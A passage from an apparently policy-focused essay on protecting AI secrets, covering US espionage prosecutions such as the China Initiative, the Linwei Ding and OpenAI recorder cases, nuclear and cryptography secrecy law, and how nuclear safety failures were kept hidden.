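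In 2016 the Justice Department responded to these failures by requiring its National Security Division in Washington to supervise all national security cases. Central supervision alone did not prevent similar failures under the China Initiative, which the division later ran.

### The China Initiative

Attorney General Jeff Sessions announced the China Initiative in November 2018. It directed the Justice Department to prioritize cases of trade-secret theft, hacking and covert influence linked to China, and to develop a strategy for "non-traditional collectors", a term that included researchers at universities and laboratories. The department grouped the cases by the country involved and never publicly defined which ones belonged to the initiative.

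Journalists at MIT Technology Review built their own database from court records and published it in December 2021. They counted 77 cases and more than 150 defendants, about a quarter of whom had been convicted. Nearly 90 percent of the people charged were of Chinese heritage. Only about a quarter of the cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, the law against stealing trade secrets. The initiative had moved towards "research integrity" cases, in which prosecutors typically accused academics of hiding foreign jobs or funding on official forms. After the journalists sent questions, the department removed some cases from its web page.

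The conviction figure makes the programme look worse than it was, because some defendants, including hackers, were living in China and could not be tried in an American court. The share of Chinese defendants is also hard to interpret, since a programme about China would be expected to find many. A better test is how often the accusations failed. In *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"* (2018), the lawyer Andrew Chongseh Kim examined economic espionage cases from before the programme. About one in five defendants of Asian descent was never proved guilty of spying or any other serious crime, roughly twice the rate for other defendants. This suggests prosecutors were charging Asian defendants on weaker evidence.

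Two research integrity cases did the programme particular damage:

- Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, was charged in 2020 with hiding a post at a Beijing university from NASA, which may not fund work with Chinese institutions. An FBI agent had started the inquiry as a search for a spy. At the trial the agent admitted using false information to put Hu on a no-fly list, and the jury could not agree. The judge acquitted Hu on every count in September 2021, finding no proof that he had meant to deceive NASA.
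- Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, was arrested in January 2021 for failing to tell the Energy Department about Chinese affiliations when he applied for a grant. A year later prosecutors dropped the case, after Energy Department officials told them that the form had not required him to disclose those ties.

Matthew Olsen, who headed the Justice Department's national security division, ended the China Initiative in February 2022. He said he had found no sign that prosecutors had acted out of bias, but that grouping cases under the initiative's name had created a harmful perception that the department treated people with ties to China differently. He kept the power to bring such cases and promised closer supervision of those involving research grants.

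Defenders of the programme can point to serious crimes. In 2021 a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, of plotting to steal jet engine technology from GE Aviation, and he received a 20-year sentence. Some academics had knowingly broken the disclosure rules. Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist with no Chinese ancestry, lied to investigators about a contract with a university in Wuhan that promised him up to $50,000 a month. By June 2020 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, had investigated 189 scientists over undisclosed foreign ties, and 54 had resigned or been fired.

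These are good reasons to enforce disclosure rules, but a funding agency can do that by withdrawing a grant, and prosecutors can reserve criminal charges for people who lie for money, as Lieber did. The rules also have to be clear beforehand. In 2022 Congress barred people working on federally funded research from joining recruitment programmes that are run by China or a few other countries and impose certain conditions, such as secrecy. Researchers can follow that rule more easily than one that prosecutors infer from a grant form.

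### What the prosecutions did to other scientists

The most detailed study of the wider effects is *Caught in the Crossfire* (PNAS, 2023), by Yu Xie, Xihong Lin and colleagues. It used the addresses on scientists' papers to find people of Chinese descent who had begun their careers in the United States and later moved abroad. The number leaving rose from about 900 in 2010 to about 2,600 in 2021, with the increase speeding up after 2018. The share going to mainland China or Hong Kong grew from 48 to 67 percent.

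The researchers also surveyed 1,304 university scientists of Chinese descent in the winter of 2021 to 2022. They found that 72 percent did not feel safe as researchers, 61 percent had thought about leaving the United States, and 45 percent of those who had won federal grants now wanted to avoid applying for them. Yet 89 percent wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

The survey went out through professional networks, and worried scientists may have been more likely to answer. The departures also coincided with the pandemic and with China's growing research budgets, and the number of Chinese scientists in the United States had itself grown, so the study can't show how many left because of the prosecutions. *The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science* (2024), by Ruixue Jia, Margaret Roberts and colleagues, compares American scientists who had worked with colleagues in China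 with those who had worked with colleagues in other countries. After the National Institutes of Health began its investigations in 2018, the first group became less productive than the second. This is firmer evidence of harm, but it measures lost research rather than departures.

Fear of investigation does not always make scientists leave, and most of the top Chinese AI researchers whom the Carnegie Endowment followed had stayed in the United States. But scientists who stay may still avoid federal grants, and a government that wants help with its most sensitive AI work would notice that loss first.

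Some members of Congress want the programme back. In September 2024 the House passed a bill to create a "CCP Initiative" in the Justice Department, but the Senate did not take it up. In 2025 the House Appropriations Committee urged the department to restore the old programme, in a report that does not have the force of law. Prosecutors can still bring the same charges without a China-specific programme.

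### Linwei Ding and Google's files

The main AI theft case began under the rules that replaced the initiative. Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. During this period he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

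Google missed most of the copying while it was happening. According to the original indictment, Google noticed an upload in December 2023, and Ding said he had only wanted a record of his work. Google then learned that he had presented his own company to investors in Beijing, searched its network logs and found the earlier copying. It would have found the copying a year sooner if it had searched the logs then.

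Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of trade-secret theft, which the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft* announced in March 2024. In February 2025 they expanded the case to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage. To prove theft, prosecutors must show that the defendant took the secrets to benefit someone other than their owner. For economic espionage, they must show that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. Economic espionage carries up to 15 years in prison per count, compared with 10 for theft.

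To prove the second offence, prosecutors relied partly on Ding's application to a government-sponsored "talent plan" in Shanghai, in which he wrote that he would help China reach international standards in computing power. They also presented evidence that he meant to help two state-controlled entities. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reported that on 29 January 2026 the jury convicted him on all 14 counts after three hours. An FBI official called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage.

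On 20 August, less than seven months after that conviction, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew that the Chinese government would benefit, but upheld the seven theft counts (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Sentencing was due on 1 September. By October Ding was appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

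The State Department then placed sanctions on five Chinese entities linked to Ding, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026). Officials can impose sanctions without persuading a jury, so the government could act against Ding's business network without proving that he had worked for Beijing.

Ding stole AI secrets, and a foreign rival stood to gain. But he took know-how about hardware, not model weights, so an enclave built to protect the weights would not have stopped him.

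### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI staff found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper behind the television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Its contents were encrypted. Executives used the room to discuss unpublished research, strategy and dealings with the government. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), security video showed Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer with no authority to attend meetings there, near the room on several dates. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports that investigators also say he used his wife's AI chatbot account to research how to build a recorder and encrypt its memory card.

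FBI agents arrested Alfozan on 9 October, three days before he was due to fly to Saudi Arabia with his family on one-way tickets. Prosecutors charged him with one count of intercepting oral communications. He pleaded not guilty in November and faces a maximum sentence of five years, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026).

The complaint does not allege spying, as AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) pointed out, but officials described the arrest in much broader terms than the charge. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said it showed why winning the "super intelligence race" was a matter of national security. The local US attorney spoke of people "who seek to steal our technology".

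Prosecutors used evidence of Saudi connections to argue that Alfozan would flee. They cited his frequent contact with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). They said the Saudi government had paid for his wife's and child's original tickets and that a Saudi military official had rebooked them after the flight was cancelled. Alfozan's lawyer said the official was a brother-in-law and that Alfozan's wife had left because of a visa problem. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay any bail the court set, which Judge Alex Tse compared to a blank cheque. On 19 October, Tse ordered Alfozan held.

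Five weeks later, on 24 November, Tse reversed himself and granted Alfozan release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a ban on leaving Northern California. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," he said. The defence had said prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting for Saudi Arabia, and prosecutors had replied that their investigation was not over (Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) relays both filings from CNBC). Court proceedings are due to begin in January 2027, according to 凤凰网's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026).

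The public evidence about the recorder is strong, though a jury has yet to test it, but the evidence about whom it was for is much weaker. As a Saudi citizen, Alfozan may have had innocent reasons for contact with officials of his own government, though the offer of unlimited bail is harder to explain. He might have been working for a state, a business, or himself.

### What separated sound cases from failed ones

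Cases were usually stronger when they began with proof that someone had taken or tried to take something than when they began with a person whose connections looked suspicious.

| Defendant | What pointed to the defendant | Main charges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen Ho Lee | Travel to China and access to warhead data | Mishandling weapons codes, found later | Guilty plea to 1 of 59 counts |
| Sherry Chen | A colleague's report of her questions | Taking data, false statements | Dropped |
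| Xi Xiaoxing | Emails that investigators misread | Wire fraud | Dropped |
| Anming Hu | Ties to a Chinese university | Hiding those ties from NASA | Acquitted |
| Linwei Ding | Network logs of his uploads | Trade-secret theft, economic espionage | Guilty of theft; espionage verdicts thrown out |
| Abdulrahman Alfozan | A hidden recorder and security video | Intercepting communications | Awaiting trial |

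The starting point affects what investigators do when they find no evidence that a suspect is a spy. If they can show that a file left the building, they can drop one suspect and look for another. If they start with a person, they tend to keep searching that person's life for some offence, and most people with long careers have made a mistake on a form. The FBI suspected Hu of spying but ended up accusing him over grant paperwork. In Lee's case, such a search uncovered a real breach, but it did not show that he was the source of the warhead leak.

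Good records therefore help innocent staff as well as the company. A laboratory that logs each transfer of its weights and requires two people to approve it can tell the FBI what left, when, and whose credentials approved it. Without those records, investigators would have to start with hundreds of employees and would again be tempted to narrow the list by foreign travel or relatives abroad.

Early technical advice would have prevented Xi's arrest, and prosecutors would have learned what Gang Chen's form required if they had called the Energy Department. In an AI case, the obvious experts work for the company that reported the theft, which has an interest in calling its secrets valuable. Prosecutors would do better to consult an independent specialist before making an arrest and to give the defence access to one as well. The defence's specialist would need a security clearance if the material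 is classified.

Narrow charges protect defendants too, because the most serious accusations can lead to long detention before anyone tests them. They also help prosecutors. The theft counts against Ding survived, but the espionage counts failed because they depended on whether he intended to benefit a government. Prosecutors can still allege foreign direction when they have evidence of it. They accused Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, and a colleague of passing private information about users, including critics of the Saudi government, to Saudi officials (US Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*). They had evidence of payments from an official, and in 2022 a jury convicted Abouammo of acting as an unregistered foreign agent, among other crimes.

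Even a sound prosecution does little to protect a model that has already been stolen. The jury reached its verdict on Ding 22 months after his indictment, while Chinese models trail American ones by about six months. The main benefit of prosecution is deterrence, which works best on people who intend to stay in the country. Abouammo's colleague, Ali Alzabarah, flew to Saudi Arabia after Twitter confronted him, and no American court has tried him.

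## Deciding which research to keep secret

Prosecutors could charge Ding with theft because Google had kept its chip files confidential. American law protects a trade secret only if the owner takes reasonable steps to guard it. Researchers have published much of what is known about building AI models, so the law doesn't protect that knowledge as a trade secret. Some people now want the government to decide which AI research must stay secret, as it does for nuclear weapons research.

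### What a leaked technique is worth

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* that algorithmic secrets matter as much as model weights and need protection years earlier. He thought laboratories were already working out the methods that much stronger models would use.

He estimated that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold each year. After four years, a developer with the best methods could do with one chip what once took about 100. A rival who stole the methods would gain at least as much as from having ten times more chips. American export controls perhaps tripled the cost of compute for Chinese laboratories, so leaking a year's worth of improvements could cancel their effect.

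At a threefold gain each year, the tenfold figure requires an American lead of about two years. Lohn put Chinese models only about half a year behind, which amounts to a factor of about 1.7. Aschenbrenner could answer that the gap is small because the secrets leak, and outsiders can't rule that out. But rivals can also catch up without spies. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a way to train models to reason by rewarding correct answers, which is close to the kind of breakthrough Aschenbrenner wanted to keep from China. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND paper by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), credits DeepSeek's success at least partly to algorithmic innovations, among which it counts distillation.

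### Why know-how is harder to contain than a file

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts and extended RAND's five security levels for model weights to cover insights, meaning any technique or design know-how that materially improves an AI system. Insights range in length from a few sentences to tens of thousands of lines of code. They found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how hard it is to steal. The attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind most language models, is simple enough to leak in a phone call or a conversation at a party.

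A laboratory can keep its weights on a few servers, but its insights are in code, documents, slides, messages and people's memories. Six of RAND's 44 routes of attack are new to the insights list, including getting employees to reveal information in conversation, approaching former employees and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The experts thought even amateurs with $1,000 could exploit former employees or exposed passwords. A company's coding assistant could also reveal one team's secrets to another if it can read all the code.

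| Insight level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Intrusion detection, monitoring software on key devices |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it, exit procedures for leavers |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, disgruntled employees | Formal compartments with codewords, no personal devices for research, monitoring of staff behaviour |
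| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Travel rules, reporting of relationships, review of publications, soundproof and shielded rooms |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Cleared staff, no remote work, living quarters on site, nobody working in two top compartments |

The upper security levels for insights restrict people far more than the equivalent levels for weights, and could determine where an engineer lives, travels and posts online. RAND's researchers describe what each level would require but do not recommend adopting any of them. They accept that a laboratory might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2.

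### Information that is born secret

Scientists began nuclear secrecy themselves. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study of possible AI controls, recounts how physicists led by Leo Szilard withheld papers in 1940 that might have helped Germany. One of the papers showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made their own measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, but never obtained enough of it. Withholding that paper may have slowed the German programme considerably, but only because the Germans had made a mistake that it would have corrected.

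Congress made nuclear secrecy permanent law in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and revised it in 1954. The law's category of Restricted Data includes all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, and on producing the special nuclear material they need, unless the government has declassified it. This information is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out alone. Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?* gives the example of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton student who designed a bomb on paper from public sources in 1976, after which the government classified his work. Ordinary classification, by contrast, requires an official to decide that particular information is secret, and it covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. Anyone who passes on Restricted Data with reason to believe that it will be used to injure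 the United States can go to prison, and the government can ask a court to stop them beforehand.

The one direct court test came in 1979, after Howard Morland used interviews and public information to write an article for *The Progressive* explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The government argued that even public facts could become dangerous when combined. On 28 March, in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (Warren, 1979), a federal judge banned publication of the technical passages until trial.

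Warren accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb from the article without a large industry, but he thought it might give a medium-sized country "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". He weighed the serious infringement of free speech if he wrongly silenced the magazine against the irreversible nuclear annihilation that could follow if he wrongly let it publish. Ayres had predicted four years earlier that judges would reason this way about plutonium. Warren also declined to appoint neutral experts, because he thought they would only add to the conflicting opinions already before him.

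The ban failed anyway when another publication, the Press Connection, printed a letter covering the bomb's design and the government dropped the case. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October (*United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, 1979), and The Progressive ran the article as its November cover story. No higher court ruled on whether the doctrine is constitutional, and Warren's decision doesn't bind other courts.

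The ban had lasted less than seven months, a short delay for a weapon that remains dangerous for decades. A court order of that length could still protect a new AI model for most of the time the model stays ahead of its rivals.

Zhang and Henderson think the Atomic Energy Act may already apply to AI. If a model explains how to build a nuclear bomb, its answer could be Restricted Data, and so could the weights of a freely downloadable model that contains the information. But the Act covers only nuclear information, so it gives the government no power over better training methods.

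### Secrecy orders on inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers any technology, but only when someone applies for a patent. Under the procedure described in USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), the patent office must withhold a patent and order secrecy if the head of an interested agency thinks that publishing the invention would harm national security. The mildest orders restrict exports, and the strictest treat the application as classified. An order lasts a year, but the agency can renew it annually.

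An inventor can petition the patent office to lift a secrecy order, but the office passes the petition to the defence agency concerned. The office expects about five such petitions a year. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, 6,471 orders were in force at the end of fiscal 2024. Agencies imposed 356 new orders that year, up from 45 in 2020, and lifted 40.

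In 2018, the government imposed 43 of its new patent secrecy orders on private inventors who didn't work for it. The Federation of American Scientists called such orders constitutionally suspect. As of 2013, nobody seemed to have challenged one in court on free speech grounds.

The Act would do little to protect AI secrets. A patent application normally becomes public, so a laboratory that wants to keep a technique secret doesn't apply for one. The Act is more useful as a warning about how long secrecy lasts when agencies can renew it with little effort and few people contest it.

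### How the government lost control of cryptography

Cryptography is the main case in which the government tried to restrict civilian research and largely gave up. In 1977 an NSA employee warned the engineers' association IEEE that presenting papers on cryptography at an international meeting might break the arms export rules. Martin Hellman of Stanford took legal advice and presented his group's work anyway. The next year the patent office imposed secrecy orders on a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, and on a voice scrambler designed by inventors in Seattle. It lifted both orders within months, after protests.

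The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then looked for a compromise. In 1981 a study group set up by the American Council on Education, which represents universities, recommended that authors voluntarily send the NSA their papers before publication. The agency could ask for changes, which authors could refuse. Some researchers took part, but the scheme fell out of use as the field grew.

The export rules lasted longer because they carried penalties. Encryption software was on the same control list as weapons. The State Department told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, that he needed a licence to publish his encryption program, Snuffle, and he sued in 1995. A federal court agreed that source code, the version of a program that people write and read, is speech, and that the licensing rules unlawfully restrained it. An appeals panel upheld this in 1999, but its ruling was cancelled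 when the court agreed to rehear the case. The government relaxed the rules in January 2000, so Bernstein won in practice but set no binding precedent. Another appeals court ruled that year that source code deserves protection as speech, although judges must also consider what the code does.

The NSA's worry was reasonable, since strong encryption protects foreign spies and criminals. But it also made online banking and private messaging possible, and public research let outsiders find and replace weak codes.

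### Which precedent fits AI

AI research resembles cryptography in most of the ways that affect whether secrecy can work. Universities and companies in many countries do AI research, and the same training methods can produce a homework helper or a hacking tool. Much of the work happens in China, where an American secrecy law has no force. By contrast, in 1946 the United States government controlled nearly all the work on atomic bombs, and a bomb design had no commercial use.

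The nuclear comparison fits better on resources. Warren stressed that a hydrogen bomb needs industry as well as knowledge, and a frontier model similarly needs large amounts of compute. This requirement protects against small groups, which can't afford the chips, but much less against China. However, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some techniques for improving a finished model need so little compute that a few people could apply them to one they had downloaded. If such a technique brought out an ability to design biological weapons, it would be much more like a bomb design than a cipher, and the case for keeping it secret would be strong.

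Control of cryptography research is in dispute again because AI systems have begun to find weaknesses in codes. In December 2026 Reuters reported that the NSA was considering security clearances and other controls for AI research on cryptography. According to UNN's *АНБ США готує жорсткі обмеження на роботу з криптографії на базі ШІ* (2026), which relayed the story, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some of their work. Castro (2026) argued in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that the controls could leave Americans more exposed, because researchers have to find weaknesses before anyone can repair them. Geller (2026) reported in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that leading companies and independent experts also objected.

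The NSA has a good argument for keeping a newly found weakness quiet until engineers can replace the code. That argument supports delaying publication of each discovery until a set deadline, which doesn't require researchers to hold clearances. Chinese companies may soon find the same weakness, so repairing it is more urgent than keeping it secret. The agency also reads foreign communications, so it has a reason to want some weaknesses left unrepaired. Clearances might therefore be convenient for the NSA even where they add little to security.

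### Proposals to classify AI research

Mark and Scher considered a scheme modelled on the Atomic Energy Act that would let agencies classify AI findings, even those made by private researchers. They concluded that no existing law allows this, so Congress would have to pass a new one. Courts now expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides questions of great economic importance, and the Defense Production Act, which presidents have used for AI before, is meant to secure supplies, not restrict them.

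The First Amendment would still be an obstacle. Judges call a ban on speech before it happens a prior restraint and presume it unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government failed to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. The test that emerged was whether publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. A paper on cheaper training would rarely meet that test, because someone would still have to build a model with the method and then misuse it. Mark and Scher think a government would need hard evidence of harm, which they didn't think existed in 2025. They also expect courts to protect algorithms, which people write and discuss, more than weights, which only machines can read. So the government would have its strongest legal powers over weights, which are also easier to secure.

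The government can more easily restrict publication by people who have agreed to secrecy. In 1980 the Supreme Court let it take the profits from a book by Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had broken a promise to submit his writings for review. A laboratory that accepted classified work could require similar promises from its staff. The constitutional limit would then mainly protect academics and independent researchers.

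Some proposals are much broader. Article VIII of the draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It*, which is meant to halt dangerous AI development, would have an international body control or ban any research that improves the methods for building frontier models, as well as research on better AI chips and alternatives to machine learning. The goal is to stop the knowledge from being produced at all, so the article has to cover nearly the whole field. A law meant only to preserve an American lead over China would need to restrict much less research.

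### What secrecy costs

Aschenbrenner acknowledged that tight security slows research, but thought a laboratory that kept 90 percent of its speed was better off than one whose discoveries were all stolen. This comparison assumes that rivals would otherwise take everything at once. He also argued that no company will accept a 10 percent slowdown if its American competitors don't, which is a good reason for a common rule.

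Suppose a rival trails by six months and secrecy slows the leader by 10 percent. If the rival could manage only half the leader's original speed without leaks, the lead would grow by almost five months in a year. If it could manage 95 percent, the lead would shrink by about half a month. If secrecy slowed the leader by 40 percent, the lead over the slower rival would grow by only about one month. The benefit of secrecy therefore depends mostly on how much Chinese progress relies on American secrets, which nobody outside the laboratories and intelligence agencies can measure well.

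Secrecy also removes people who might notice mistakes. The wrong German measurement of graphite survived because the correct one stayed unpublished, and an American laboratory that stopped exchanging results could persist in its own mistakes for the same reason. (Secrecy about accidents and safety tests raises further problems.)

The government normally gives security clearances only to citizens. Classifying the central techniques of AI would therefore exclude many foreign researchers from the work, even without an explicit ban based on nationality. Other researchers might leave because they could no longer publish.

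### Keeping a few techniques secret

A laboratory can avoid much of this burden through bounded secrecy, which limits secrecy to defined information, places and people while everyone else works in the open. Aschenbrenner thought that only dozens of people at a laboratory need the full details of any one breakthrough, although thousands across the industry had access to the most important secrets when he wrote. He pointed to trading firms that keep their edge even though an employee could give it away in an hour's conversation. If a laboratory of 3,000 people had five secret techniques, each known to a separate group of 40, only 200 people would work under strict rules, and a spy in one group would learn only one technique.

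Researchers often need to combine ideas from several groups, which makes it hard to keep the groups completely separate. People also change jobs, and California doesn't enforce most contracts that forbid staff from joining a competitor. Compartments limit how much a departing engineer knows, though they can't make the engineer forget it.

The properties that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list can help developers choose which techniques to keep secret. A training trick is worth protecting if it leaves no trace in the finished model and rivals are unlikely to rediscover it for years. The general idea of having a model reason before answering isn't worth protecting, because anyone can see it in the product.

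Companies have already become more secretive without a government order. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and listed its training data, while its 2023 report on GPT-4 left out both, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back some papers on generative AI for six months. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that the leading laboratories had stopped publishing their advances, but he gave no figures. These examples show that secrecy has increased, but not by how much.

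Companies keep research secret mainly to stay ahead of competitors, so they may guard a cheaper training method closely but publish a cheap way of bringing out dangerous abilities, because it earns them nothing. A government reviewer could help with papers on dangerous abilities, and the 1981 cryptography scheme shows that authors will sometimes cooperate with voluntary review. If Congress wanted binding review, it could let any hold on a paper lapse after a few weeks unless officials gave a judge written reasons for it. The burden would then fall on the agency that wanted secrecy, whereas under patent secrecy orders it falls on the person silenced.

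## Keeping safety failures visible under secrecy

Withholding a research paper mostly inconveniences other researchers, but keeping an accident secret can stop people from learning that they are in danger. It also usually protects very little, since an account of how a plant caught fire is not much use to someone building a bomb. Nuclear officials kept accidents quiet anyway, sometimes under rules meant for weapons secrets and sometimes out of habit.

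### Five hazards the public learned about late

In October 1957 a reactor that made plutonium for British bombs caught fire at Windscale, in north-west England, and spread radioactive iodine over nearby farms. The public knew about the fire because officials banned the sale of milk from about 200 square miles, but did not see the full inquiry report. The weapons scientist William Penney finished it within weeks, and it described poor instruments, inadequate written instructions and muddled responsibilities. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan published only a summary, because he was asking the United States to share nuclear secrets again and feared that opponents in Congress would use the report against Britain. The full report was still secret during Parker's 1977 inquiry into a new plant at the same site, and was released in January 1988 under the 30-year rule for government papers. The fire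 had also released polonium, which the reactor made for bomb triggers, but official estimates of the resulting cancers left it out until 1983.

At Savannah River in South Carolina, Du Pont ran reactors that made plutonium and tritium for American warheads. In a 1985 memo, a Du Pont scientist listed 30 significant incidents going back to 1957. They included a 1960 restart in which the power rose far too fast and a rod that melted in 1970, contaminating a room that took months to clean. Congressional committees made the memo public on 30 September 1988. Du Pont had told the Atomic Energy Commission's local office about the incidents, but officials in Washington said nobody had passed the news on to them. They blamed a habit of secrecy that dated from the wartime bomb project.

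Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that shaped plutonium into warhead parts, had serious fires in September 1957 and May 1969. After the 1957 fire, the AEC told reporters that no significant contamination had spread. Local scientists asked for soil tests outside the plant after the 1969 fire, without success, so one of them, the chemist Edward Martell, took samples himself and found plutonium. The AEC then confirmed the contamination and traced most of it to leaking drums of waste oil, which people living nearby also hadn't known about.

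The fourth case happened under a modern regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In March 2006 about 35 litres of highly enriched uranium solution leaked at the Nuclear Fuel Services plant in Erwin, Tennessee, which makes fuel for the US Navy's reactors. Nobody was hurt, but some of the solution could have collected in a lift shaft and started a chain reaction that killed a worker. Two years earlier the NRC had agreed with the naval reactors office to mark papers about the plant "Official Use Only", a label for unclassified documents that an agency doesn't want to publish. The NRC ordered safety changes without publishing the order, so residents lost their chance to ask for a hearing. They learned of the leak in 2007 from the NRC's annual report to Congress, which by law must include "abnormal occurrences". After members of Congress complained, the commission released more than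 1,700 documents.

In the last case, no accident had happened. NRC engineers had studied what would happen to nuclear plants if dams upstream failed, and in March 2012 the agency published the study with large parts blacked out. Richard Perkins, who had led it, complained to the agency's inspector general that staff had labelled safety findings security-sensitive to hide them from the public. His colleague Lawrence Criscione wrote to the NRC's chairman, and copied members of Congress, about the Oconee plant in South Carolina, where a dam failure could send water over the flood defences. The NRC replied that terrorists might use such details to choose a dam to attack. Journalists obtained the withheld findings that autumn. The inspector general's office investigated Criscione over his letter, but prosecutors declined to charge him.

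### What kept the hazards hidden

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) made bombs and inspected its own bomb plants. Britain's Atomic Energy Authority ran Windscale and chose a member of its own board to investigate the fire there. Any accident either agency admitted counted against its own programme. Congress split the AEC in the mid-1970s, but only the commercial plants got a separate regulator. The agency that ran the weapons plants, which later became part of the Department of Energy, still oversaw them.

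Separating regulation from promotion was not enough, though, because the Tennessee spill and the flood study both involved the NRC, which doesn't promote nuclear power. The problem in those cases was the "Official Use Only" label. To classify a document, an official has to identify some damage that disclosure would do, but this label required much less. Staff applied it to everything about one plant, so it covered the spill as well as the composition of submarine fuel.

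In every one of these cases, there was also no outsider with both permission to investigate the hazard and the power to make someone respond. Du Pont's incident reports went no further than a local office. Martell could investigate Rocky Flats without permission only because the plutonium had blown past the fence.

When hidden hazards became known, it was rarely because the officials responsible had decided to disclose them. The Tennessee spill came out about a year after it happened because of the statutory duty to inform Congress, while the Windscale report and the earliest Savannah River incidents stayed secret for three decades. Even a one-year delay is longer than a frontier model usually keeps its lead.

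### A watchdog with clearances

In 1988, the year of the Savannah River disclosures, Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to oversee safety at the weapons plants. The president appoints its five members, all civilian experts in nuclear safety, with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to the same party, according to the DNFSB. Its cleared staff can enter the plants, read secret documents and question workers. The board issues recommendations that the energy secretary has to answer in public, but it can't fine anyone or close a building. It also publishes its resident inspectors' regular reports online.

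The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has shown that an outsider can publicise a danger at a secret plant without giving away secrets such as how to make warhead parts. In 2009 it warned that an earthquake followed by a fire at Los Alamos's plutonium building could expose people nearby to far more radiation than the Department of Energy's guidelines allowed. The department accepted the board's recommendation and strengthened the building.

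But the board depends on the government it criticises. In May 2018 the Energy Department issued an order that sharply limited the board's access to contractors, as Defense Daily's *Federal Safety Board Details Fears of Lost Access at Nuclear Weapons Sites* reported. Congress responded the following year by requiring in law that the board have prompt and unfettered access.

An administration can also leave a safety board's seats empty. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) had not had all five members since before the pandemic, and a retirement in January 2025 left it with two, one short of a quorum (DNFSB Office of the Inspector General, 2025). The acting chairman's term ended in October, leaving Patricia Lee as the only member (Shetty, *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*, 2025). A 2019 law that stopped most members from serving past their terms made the shortage of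 members worse (GAO, *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, 2025). The Spokesman-Review reported that after a year without a quorum, the board would be able to offer little more than advice that the Energy Department could ignore.

During the government shutdown in the 2026 fiscal year, the Energy Department furloughed most of the federal employees who oversee the weapons complex, for the first time in recent history, while contractors went on handling nuclear material. Lee told the energy secretary in April 2026 that the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board had continued its inspections throughout (DNFSB, 2026). An outside watchdog is most useful when internal oversight is reduced, and nobody could have set one up in time after the shutdown began.

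### Secret rules for reviewing models

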